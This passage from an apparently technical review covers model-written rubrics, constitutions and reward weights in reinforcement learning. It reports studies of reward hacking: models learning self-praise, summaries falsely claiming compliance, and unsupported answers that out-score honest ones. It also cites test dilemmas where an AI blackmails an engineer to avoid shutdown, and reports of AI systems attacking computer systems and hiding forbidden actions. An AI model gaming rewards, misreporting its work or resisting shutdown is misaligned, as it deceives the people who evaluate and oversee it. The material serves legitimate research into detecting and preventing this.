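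Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence that this imbalance causes the decline is only correlational. They compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training and found that answers meeting more "presence" criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so these answers may contain more errors only because they are longer. The experiment in *From Refuse to Richness* is better evidence of cause, because there the decline in fully supported answers disappeared once the reward also covered factual support.

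Some gaps in a rubric are hard to foresee. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in existing criteria from bad behaviours that the rubric does not cover because they appear only as the model trains.

### Rubrics that require a false claim

A rubric can also require the wrong answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, gave eleven rubric-writing models questions that demand a firm conclusion and evidence that does not support one. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence included no trials of prevention, so an honest answer would explain that nobody can calculate the figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on the prevention criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

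Qin and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it. They counted a rubric as exploited if this answer made an unsupported claim and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. Over 150 questions, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% to 26%, depending on which model wrote them. On a harder subset of 45 questions, the lowest rate for any writer model was 36%. Reference rubrics based on a hidden statement of what the evidence supported were never exploited on this subset. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three writer models that received it, but their rates on the hard questions were still between 22% and 49%.

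These percentages depend heavily on the model that judges whether a claim is unsupported. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, switching that model changed the exploitation rate from 33% to 76%. The experiment also involved no training. The attacking model could read the rubric, whereas a model in training receives only its scores and has to find a weakness by trial and error.

### How a verifier's bias becomes a habit

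Models in training do find weaknesses in model-written rubrics. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained with Rubric-ARM, which uses a language model trained to write rubrics. On a test of 541 prompts with precise instructions, the trained model ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these claimed that the answer had followed the instructions. The untrained model did this 10 times and made one such claim. Models trained with other rubric rewards developed this habit far less. The model trained with Rubric-ARM also broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters.

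Perhaps the verifier was more lenient with answers that vouched for themselves, but an ordinary training run cannot confirm this because a verifier may have several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a known bias on purpose. One judge model gives a normal rubric score. A second checks for a single irrelevant feature, and if it finds the feature, the response receives a bonus:

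reward = normal rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for one of four features: particular words, a blessing phrase, self-praise or a set layout. They tried each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the normal rubric score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the set layout on HealthBench. The researchers think the model produced these too rarely to discover the bonus.

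Hacking counted as having started once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. This happened as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
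| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The model took longer to adopt features with low ratios, probably because ordinary training was discouraging them. When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

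Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The set layout spread much more slowly. Even when asked to produce it, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The measured damage varied by benchmark. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after normal training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct model with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the normally trained model scored 8.5. A developer who checked only a benchmark like Arena-Hard could conclude that the hacked model was better.

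Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimate of the starting point was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the layout run. Two simpler monitors, which examined the answers one step at a time, each missed three runs. The agent doesn't repair the reward. A single artificial bias is probably easier to spot than the overlapping biases of a real verifier, and the experiment can't show how often real verifiers have a bias strong enough to cause this much trouble.

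### Changing the rubric at every step

With a fixed rubric, a model can keep earning credit for the same habit. If opening every answer with a bulleted list satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized", the model receives that credit at every training step and on every prompt with a similar criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random fraction *f* of the criteria at each step, keeps at least three, and computes the usual weighted score from the rest. Within a step, it scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable.

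Dropout does not change which responses have the advantage on average, but it makes some advantages less reliable. If *d*ₖ is the number of points by which a response beats its group's average on criterion *k*, and the program drops each criterion independently, then before GRPO's rescaling the response's lead has

mean = (1 − *f*) × Σ *d*ₖ and variance = *f*(1 − *f*) × Σ *d*ₖ².

Suppose *f* is 0.5 and two responses each lead by 5 points in total. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other leads by one point on each of five criteria. Both leads average 2.5 points under dropout, but the first has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the second only 1.1. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gives the learning algorithm a noisier signal than a broad improvement does. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that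 it explains their results.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's average score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

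| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved science results at every model size. The medical gains were smaller and could be due to chance. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, against 26.2 for the first and 23.2 without dropout. Too much dropout may also hurt results. With 60% of the criteria removed, the largest medical model scored 27.7, slightly less than it did without dropout.

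Model-written rubrics often repeat themselves, which weakens ordinary dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each criterion independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain is again from the 4-billion-parameter medical model and compares the later run of each method. In that model's earlier runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

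Even where dropout works, it only slows the decline. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Its peak score without dropout was 67.5%, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. A developer who can identify the peak would therefore do better to stop there than to add dropout and keep training. Dropout also only removes criteria, so it cannot add a penalty for false claims or padding if the rubric lacks one.

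### Would human-written rubrics be harder to exploit?

None of these experiments trained the same model on the same prompts with human-written and model-written rubrics and compared how much it exploited each. The limited evidence suggests that whether a human or a model wrote the rubric matters little for verifier errors and possibly more for gaps in the rubric.

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics used in the experiment with artificial biases, but the model still exploited the verifier's bias in three of the four runs that used them. A carefully written criterion doesn't prevent a verifier from giving extra credit for self-praise.

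The physicians' HealthBench rubrics seem to have fewer gaps than RubricHub's. Mahmoud and colleagues classify 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics as going to correctness or to avoiding something, compared with 8.6% in RubricHub. Judgments made with the physicians' rubrics also agreed with judgments made without a rubric on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for RubricHub's. But the comparison is unfair to RubricHub, because the prompts were different and the model had trained against RubricHub's rubrics, which gave it the opportunity to find their particular gaps.

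*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison by having language models judge 1,147 pairs of answers, using either a rubric the judging model had written or one written by people. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the human-written rubrics. The models were good at checking what the prompt stated but often missed what it implied, such as the need for rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The benchmark deliberately favours hard cases, including pairs where the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so the difference on everyday prompts may be smaller.

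That experiment tested judging, however, and a rubric that picks the better of two finished answers may still fail once a model trains against it. In the closest training comparison, Gunjal and colleagues found that human-written and model-written rubrics led to nearly equal HealthBench scores. They did not measure false credits or have judges compare the answers without a rubric, so the trained models could have exploited the two kinds of rubric to different degrees despite their similar scores.

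## Model-written principles and constitutions

A constitution has to cover every prompt, including those nobody anticipated, so a mistake in one of its principles affects responses to more prompts than a mistake in a rubric does.

### The starting point: people write, a model applies

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose the principles themselves and trained the model in two stages. In the first stage, the model answered a prompt, criticised its answer using a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and these choices replaced human preference labels as the source of reward for reinforcement learning. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue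 with a constitution, whereas the values behind thousands of human comparisons are left unstated.

That first constitution had fewer than 350 words, and Bai and colleagues said they had picked its principles ad hoc for research. For the first released version of Claude, in 2023, Anthropic borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. Anthropic turned this material into instructions of the form "please choose the response that is...", and the model's role was still to apply them.

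### Principles inferred from people's choices

Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, works backwards from a dataset of human preferences to a short list of principles that would account for them. Each entry in the dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Beyond Preferences*. A language model generates principles that could explain each choice. A program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and the principles that best predict people's choices become the constitution.

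A choice can have several explanations, though, and the model may guess the wrong one. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The annotator preferred the other, which is longer and asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator wrote that the first response was a little snarky and dismissive, but from the choice alone, a model could easily infer that people like detailed answers.

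Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore gives the model that writes the constitution people's reasons as well as their choices. Half of the constitution comes from the written justifications in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset. The other half comes from PRISM, a survey in which people described how AI should behave before chatting with any of the models in the study. For both halves, GPT-4.1 or its smaller version rewrites what people said as general principles, a program groups the results, and GPT-4.1 summarises the five most typical principles in each group.

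For the half based on preferences, each principle then gets the score

correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to 10 comparisons and right about all of them scores 10/19, or 0.53, while one that is relevant to 200 and right about 140 scores 140/209, or 0.67. This makes it harder for a principle to score well by chance, but it also penalizes principles for rare and dangerous situations, where a constitution may matter most. Such situations rarely come up in the data. Safety appeared in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 justifications and 10.7% of the PRISM statements, and fairness appeared in 0.7% and 11.5%, respectively. People comparing two answers from a model that already behaves well have little reason to mention either.

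The survey statements can't be used to predict choices between responses, so the program ranks groups of them by how similar in meaning the statements in each group are. High similarity shows that several people said much the same thing, but not that anyone else would agree.

To compare the two methods, Bell and colleagues generated a ten-principle constitution with each and showed both to 51 people. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 the inverse one. For governing AI across the United States, 40 preferred the grounded constitution, 10 preferred the inverse one, and one rated them equally. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and the inverse principles averaged higher on all nine questions. The paper reports no significant difference on six of its seven quality measures, but its printed intervals exclude zero for two of those six, fairness and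 resistance to distortion, both in favour of the inverse principles.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people who see two lists side by side notice what one of them lacks. One participant preferred the grounded constitution because only it dealt with false or harmful information, and all 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. This suggests that the advantage came from the survey half. Inverse Constitutional AI had no access to the survey, so the experiment doesn't show how much the annotators' reasons contributed.

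The difference carried over into training. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, one under each constitution, using critique, revision and model-made comparisons. The copies scored 62.4% and 62.1% on general knowledge and were also nearly level on a test of social bias. The model with the grounded constitution made harmful or violent suggestions on 11% of 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, compared with 37% for the other. The researchers coded these answers themselves to avoid exposing paid raters to toxic material.

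In this method, participants supplied the choices, reasons and values, the model supplied the wording, and the researchers set the selection rules. None of the participants saw the finished principles, so Bell and colleagues call them candidates that developers should take back to the people concerned before training on them.

### Principles from failures and for single queries

IterAlign, a 2024 method by Chen, Wen and colleagues, starts from a model's bad answers instead of people's preferences. Researchers give the model prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, and a stronger model picks out the bad ones and proposes principles that would have prevented them. The first model revises its answers to follow these principles and trains on the revisions, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues reported that this made several models less harmful. The method has no separate test of whether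 a proposed principle is good, so the principles depend mostly on what the stronger model judges to be a failure. They also don't cover kinds of failure that the prompts never provoke.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, dropped the fixed list of principles in a 2025 method called self-principled critique tuning. The model reads a query and some candidate responses, writes principles suited to that query, and uses them to critique and score each response. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its scores favour the response already known to be better. To make the scores more reliable, the researchers sample several sets of principles and critiques and combine their scores, using another model to filter out poor sets. They found that the judgements improved with more samples.

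Principles used for only one query are similar to prompt-specific rubrics. Like the rubrics in OpenRubrics, they can be no better than the preferences used to check them.

### Choosing among candidate principles

A model that can turn any source into principles soon produces far too many. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 495 statements about good and bad behaviour from Anthropic's constitution, a public consultation, psychological theories of values and other sources. The researchers cut these to 185, mainly by keeping only the consultation statements that drew the most agreement or disagreement. A language model then rewrote each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...". The researchers checked the instructions by hand and left 88.5% unchanged.

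The small model Llama-3-8B next applied all 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the best principles for helpfulness, at 68.5%, was to choose the response "that provides the better answer". This principle doesn't define a better answer, so the model had to rely on its own judgment, and it probably relied heavily on that judgment when applying the more specific principles too.

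Kyrychenko and colleagues found that principles describing what to do matched people's choices more often than principles describing what to avoid. The odds of a match were 27% higher, which would raise a 55% match rate to about 61%.

To shorten the list, they used a technique from psychology for trimming questionnaires. A program links principles that lead to the same choices and sorts them into groups. It drops near-duplicates, repeats the grouping on resampled data, and keeps the principles that have strong links and nearly always land in the same group. This reduced the list from 185 principles to 14. The procedure doesn't need data on which responses people preferred, so it takes less work to run. But without that data it measures only redundancy and stability, so a bad principle could remain on the list if it is distinctive and consistent.

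In a separate test, Kyrychenko and colleagues used the same technique to select 15 of the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution. They trained one Llama-3-8B model on all 58 principles and another on only those 15.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
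| Handling requests for misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |
| Average win rate against the starting model, judged by the 58 principles | | 0.455 | 0.459 |

The short constitution worked about as well as the long one, and better against attempts to bypass safeguards. But when a judge compared the answers using the constitution's own principles, both trained models lost to the untrained model slightly more often than they won (last row). They did well on non-aggression and on caution about medical advice, with win rates above 0.6, and badly on broad principles about ethics and humanity, with rates below 0.3.

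Three of the four principles with the lowest win rates were among the 15. The short constitution gave each of these nearly four times the weight in training, but the model followed them no better. The judge may account for some of the shortfall. It was again Llama-3-8B, which had agreed with people only modestly, and the prompts came from a dataset about harmful requests, on which a cautious answer may look unfriendly or indifferent. Still, the safety scores improved without the model coming to follow its constitution as a whole, so a developer can't infer from better safety scores that a model follows its constitution.

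### How much the text matters

Comparing pairs of responses is a rather indirect way to teach a model a document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on texts written by language models. Some of these texts were about Anthropic's constitution, in the style of pretraining documents, and others were stories in which a fictional AI behaves as the constitution recommends.

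The main test put the model in a fictional dilemma, such as one in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. A large set of the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them dealt with situations like these. In a further experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on how AIs behave in the texts it first learned from, many of them science fiction, and that the new documents change this default.

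The researchers also tried training on chat transcripts. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 3% |
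| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice set was the smallest, at 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the larger set of test-like dilemmas, but the model trained on it did better on a separate, broader assessment. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer given the relevant section of the constitution, and most of the benefit disappeared without that step. The constitution influenced training here through a model that read it and wrote the examples, and another model might have interpreted the same section differently.

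These results show that training on such material helps, but they reveal less about the effect of the constitution's particular wording, because the comparison models had seen no such documents. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on wording. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

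OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much smaller effect. Researchers trained a model on documents that showed either aligned or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents made the model worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods might not carry over to other developers.

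Later experience at Anthropic is also mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with some of the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on test-like dilemmas lowered the score on the test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. They also saw signs that the constitution's values had attached to a character more than to the model. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and trained models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

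A constitution also doesn't control the other rewards in training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. Preventing that would require rewards consistent with the constitution, which they list as an unsolved problem.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of borrowed rules with a long document that explains the reasons behind its values. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave and says that Anthropic uses it at several stages of training.

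People wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, with help from Claude. According to its acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature. Several Claude models gave feedback on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text" for the human authors. The cover of the January edition (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among the authors.

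Claude models wrote some of the principles that later Claude models train on, at least in draft. The acknowledgements don't identify the passages, and the first drafts may have changed completely over the several rounds of revision that Askell led, so readers can't tell which ideas came from a model and which from a person. Anthropic had trained those Claude models on earlier principles, which makes the process mildly recursive. In the document, Anthropic looks forward to more such contributions, perhaps including some from the model being trained.

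Anthropic already asks current Claude models for their views on Claude's constitution and says it would like more formal ways of doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes requiring the company to consult both Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them.

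## Value choices a model makes when the instructions leave them open

An instruction can include two aims without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. A reward function has to express that tradeoff in numbers, so the model writing it has to choose them.

Suppose someone asks for a reward that makes a car drive "quickly and safely", and training could produce either of two policies. Policy A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.7 for safety. Policy B scores 0.6 for speed and 0.95 for safety.

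| Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.845 |

Equal weights favour policy A, while weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety favour policy B. The policies tie when speed has a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45. "Quickly and safely" is compatible with weights on either side of that, so the model's choice of weights determines which policy the car follows.

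A threshold can decide which policy wins, whatever the weights are. If the reward is zero for any policy that scores below 0.8 on safety, B wins even when speed has a weight of 0.9. Leaving something out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If the safety score counts only injuries to people inside the car, injuries to cyclists don't affect it.

More specific instructions leave the model less to decide. In *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes reward components from the user's explicit requirements, then adjusts their weights until the trained policy meets those requirements. On a simulated task, this took only 5.2 rounds on average, even when a weight started out wrong by a factor of 500. The model adjusted the weights only to meet requirements the user had already stated.

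### Deciding which mothers get a call

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. A live call from a health worker can encourage a mother to keep listening. There are far more mothers than health workers can call, so a program has to choose whom they call each week.

Researchers model this as a *restless multi-armed bandit*. A mother counts as engaged if she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. Her state can change whether or not anyone calls her, which is why the problem is called "restless". The program uses its limited calls on the mothers for whom it expects a call to add most to the total reward. The usual reward is 1 for each engaged mother and 0 for everyone else.

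Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, had Google's Gemini Pro rewrite this reward to follow a short command, such as one to favour older mothers. The command is the only human input the method needs. The search works much like Eureka's but has no fitness function. Instead, a simulator shows how engagement under each candidate reward is spread across age, income and education groups, and Gemini Pro, which also wrote the candidates, picks the one that seems to fit the command best.

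Behari and colleagues tested 16 commands in a simulation based on anonymised data from 7,668 mothers. They also wrote their own reward for each command to express what they meant by it. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a policy trained on the researchers' reward scores 1, Gemini Pro's rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the usual reward.

The printed examples show how much the commands left open. For a command to favour older mothers, the researchers weighted engagement in the oldest group 21 times as heavily as in any other (2.1 against 0.1). Gemini Pro's first draft weighted it 1.7 times as heavily, and its revised draft only 1.2 times. Another command was to emphasise both ends of the age range. The researchers weighted the oldest and youngest mothers equally, but Gemini Pro's final reward gave the youngest about 40% more weight.

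One command concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. Gemini Pro's first draft also included mothers who could not read and those who took calls in the evening. Its revision covered only mothers who used a husband's phone and had a link to certain health organisations.

The score of 0.93 measures agreement with the researchers' reading of each command, but other readings are reasonable too. A health worker who asks to "favour" older mothers may well mean something closer to 1.2 times than 21 times.

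### Separating the drafting from the choice

A command about one group also affects groups it doesn't mention. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that when a version of the earlier system followed a command to prioritise low-income mothers, highly educated mothers became less engaged. Because income and education are correlated, directing more calls to low-income mothers left fewer for highly educated ones, which a user could easily miss.

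When a command named two groups, the system sometimes picked a reward that helped one group far more than the other. At other times it picked a reward that was worse for both groups than another candidate it had already written.

In Verma and colleagues' method, the language model still writes 20 candidates for each command, but it no longer makes the final choice. A separate component scores every candidate on each part of the command, and the user chooses the rule that combines the scores. The table shows how three standard rules would choose among three invented candidates, scored by how much each helps the two groups.

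| Candidate | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The *utilitarian* rule maximises the sum of the scores and picks candidate 1, the *Nash* rule maximises their product and picks candidate 2, and the *egalitarian* rule maximises the lower score and picks candidate 3. Each rule reflects a view about fairness, but the user can see that view and switch to another.

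Users can also add a clause asking the system to leave other groups' engagement unchanged. In the next table, the gain is the percentage rise in engagement, summed over the groups in the command. The side effect is how far engagement moved between other groups.

| Who chooses the reward | Clause against side effects | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3 | 0.276 |
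| Utilitarian rule | No | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Utilitarian rule | Yes | 15.4 | 0.099 |

When the language model made the choice, adding the clause eliminated the gain and barely reduced the side effect. With the utilitarian rule, the clause cut the side effect by about two-thirds without reducing the gain. These results come from simulations, and the researchers had to invent the probabilities that a call would change a mother's behaviour because health workers had made too few calls to estimate them well.

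The rule is only as good as the scores it combines. Verma and colleagues proved that if every estimated score lies between α and 1/α times the true score, the chosen reward falls short of the best candidate by at most 1 − α². If α is 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. But in the method's most successful version, the language model also writes the reward that defines each score. If it misunderstands "older", all the scores for that part of the command contain the same mistake, and the guarantee offers little protection.

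### Leaving part of the objective fixed

Some later systems restrict what the model can change. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the organisation's existing reward and lets the model add only a small bonus or penalty for each demographic group.

The simulation also shows that a human-written reward can contain a hidden value choice. Half of the 800 simulated mothers had high incomes, but a policy trained only on the existing reward, which doesn't mention income, gave them 78% of the calls. Presumably the policy favoured these mothers because calling them raised total engagement more.

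When the instruction was to favour low-income mothers, their share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%, above the prompt's target of 50%. The feedback to the model may have contributed to the overshoot. In a printed log for another preference, the program reports that the 50% target has been met and then recommends a larger bonus to reach it.

Xiong and Tambe prove that, under certain assumptions, their method reaches a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. Both driving policies in the earlier example are Pareto-optimal, since A is faster and B is safer, so the proof doesn't determine which one results. It assumes that the model's bonuses correspond to some weighting of the two aims, which the user never sees or sets.

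*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit part of the trade-off between following expert advice and covering more people when choosing which rural health posts to upgrade. A language model reads experts' written advice and proposes how many posts to upgrade in each district. An ordinary program then picks the sites, and people can set two numbers, α and β, to limit how much coverage is lost by following the advice. At least a share α of the sites must each add at least a fraction β of the coverage that the best available site would add. This guarantees that the final plan achieves at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage, which is 63% when both numbers are 1 and 22% when both are 0.5, though actual coverage can be much higher. There is no such guarantee for how well the plan follows the advice, and a language model also wrote the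 measure of that.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, address the ambiguity during training. They fine-tune a model to write rewards for ARMMAN's calls, using another language model's judgments of which of two rewards better fits a command. If the judge gives a probability *q* that one reward is better, training allows for an error of up to √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)), where ρ sets the degree of caution. This allowance is about five times larger at *q* = 0.5 than at *q* = 0.99. The method makes the writer model more cautious when the judge is unsure, but it does little when the judge is confident in a reading the health workers never intended, an error that could be detected only by asking them.

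The deployed call programme is older than this research. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), which covers five years of the programme, mentions steering by language model only as one of the research projects that grew out of it.

### Inferring a model's priorities from dilemmas

Behari and colleagues could compare the model's weights with their own. For most subjects, researchers have no such reference, but they can present a model with dilemmas and see which values its choices tend to favor. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 models from six families and gave the same dilemmas to 1,649 adults in the United States.

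Each of the ten dilemmas sets two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The autonomy option is to write the letter, and the helpfulness option is to go through the user's finances first. Each model answered every dilemma in 21 wordings, with the two options in both orders, for 420 trials per model. An answer counted only if the model picked the same value in both orders. A value's weight is its share of the answers that counted.

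The weight on autonomy fell in five of the six families between the oldest and newest versions tested. The last two columns show how often the autonomy option won in two dilemmas with little at stake for safety, the resignation letter and a satirical sketch.

| Family | Change in autonomy weight | Autonomy choices, oldest version | Autonomy choices, newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.008 | 11 of 33 | 11 of 39 |
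| GPT | −0.076 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 42 |
| Gemini | −0.130 | 10 of 35 | 0 of 39 |
| Llama | −0.036 | 5 of 36 | 0 of 41 |
| DeepSeek | −0.092 | 18 of 27 | 1 of 35 |
| Grok | +0.089 | 11 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

People chose autonomy 54% of the time in these two dilemmas. Claude's decline is too small to distinguish from noise, so the evidence is strong for four families rather than five. A test that uses the order of all the versions gives a probability of 0.013 that a trend this consistent would arise by chance. If every family counts equally, including the two with only two versions each, the probability is 0.18.

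The weights add up to 1, so a model that puts more weight on equity must put less on something else. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, which limits its weight to about 0.4 for a model that answers consistently. This design makes it nearly inevitable that no model gives any value more than half the weight, as Mitic and colleagues report. The highest weight on safety, 0.394, probably belongs to a model that chose safety almost every time it was an option.

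The labels on the options also matter. In the resignation dilemma, the "helpfulness" option ends with the AI writing whatever the user decides, which many people would call respecting autonomy. Most of the human participants also preferred it. The satire dilemma is better evidence of a real difference between people and models, because 74% of people chose to write the sketch as its creator wanted, while 30% of the models' answers did.

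The researchers tested the models' default behaviour, without instructions about which values to favour, and they can't explain why it changed. They also didn't ask the models to write objectives. A model that rarely picks the autonomy option might still include respect for the user's decision in a rubric, so a direct test would have to examine the rubrics.

### Visible weights and shared defaults

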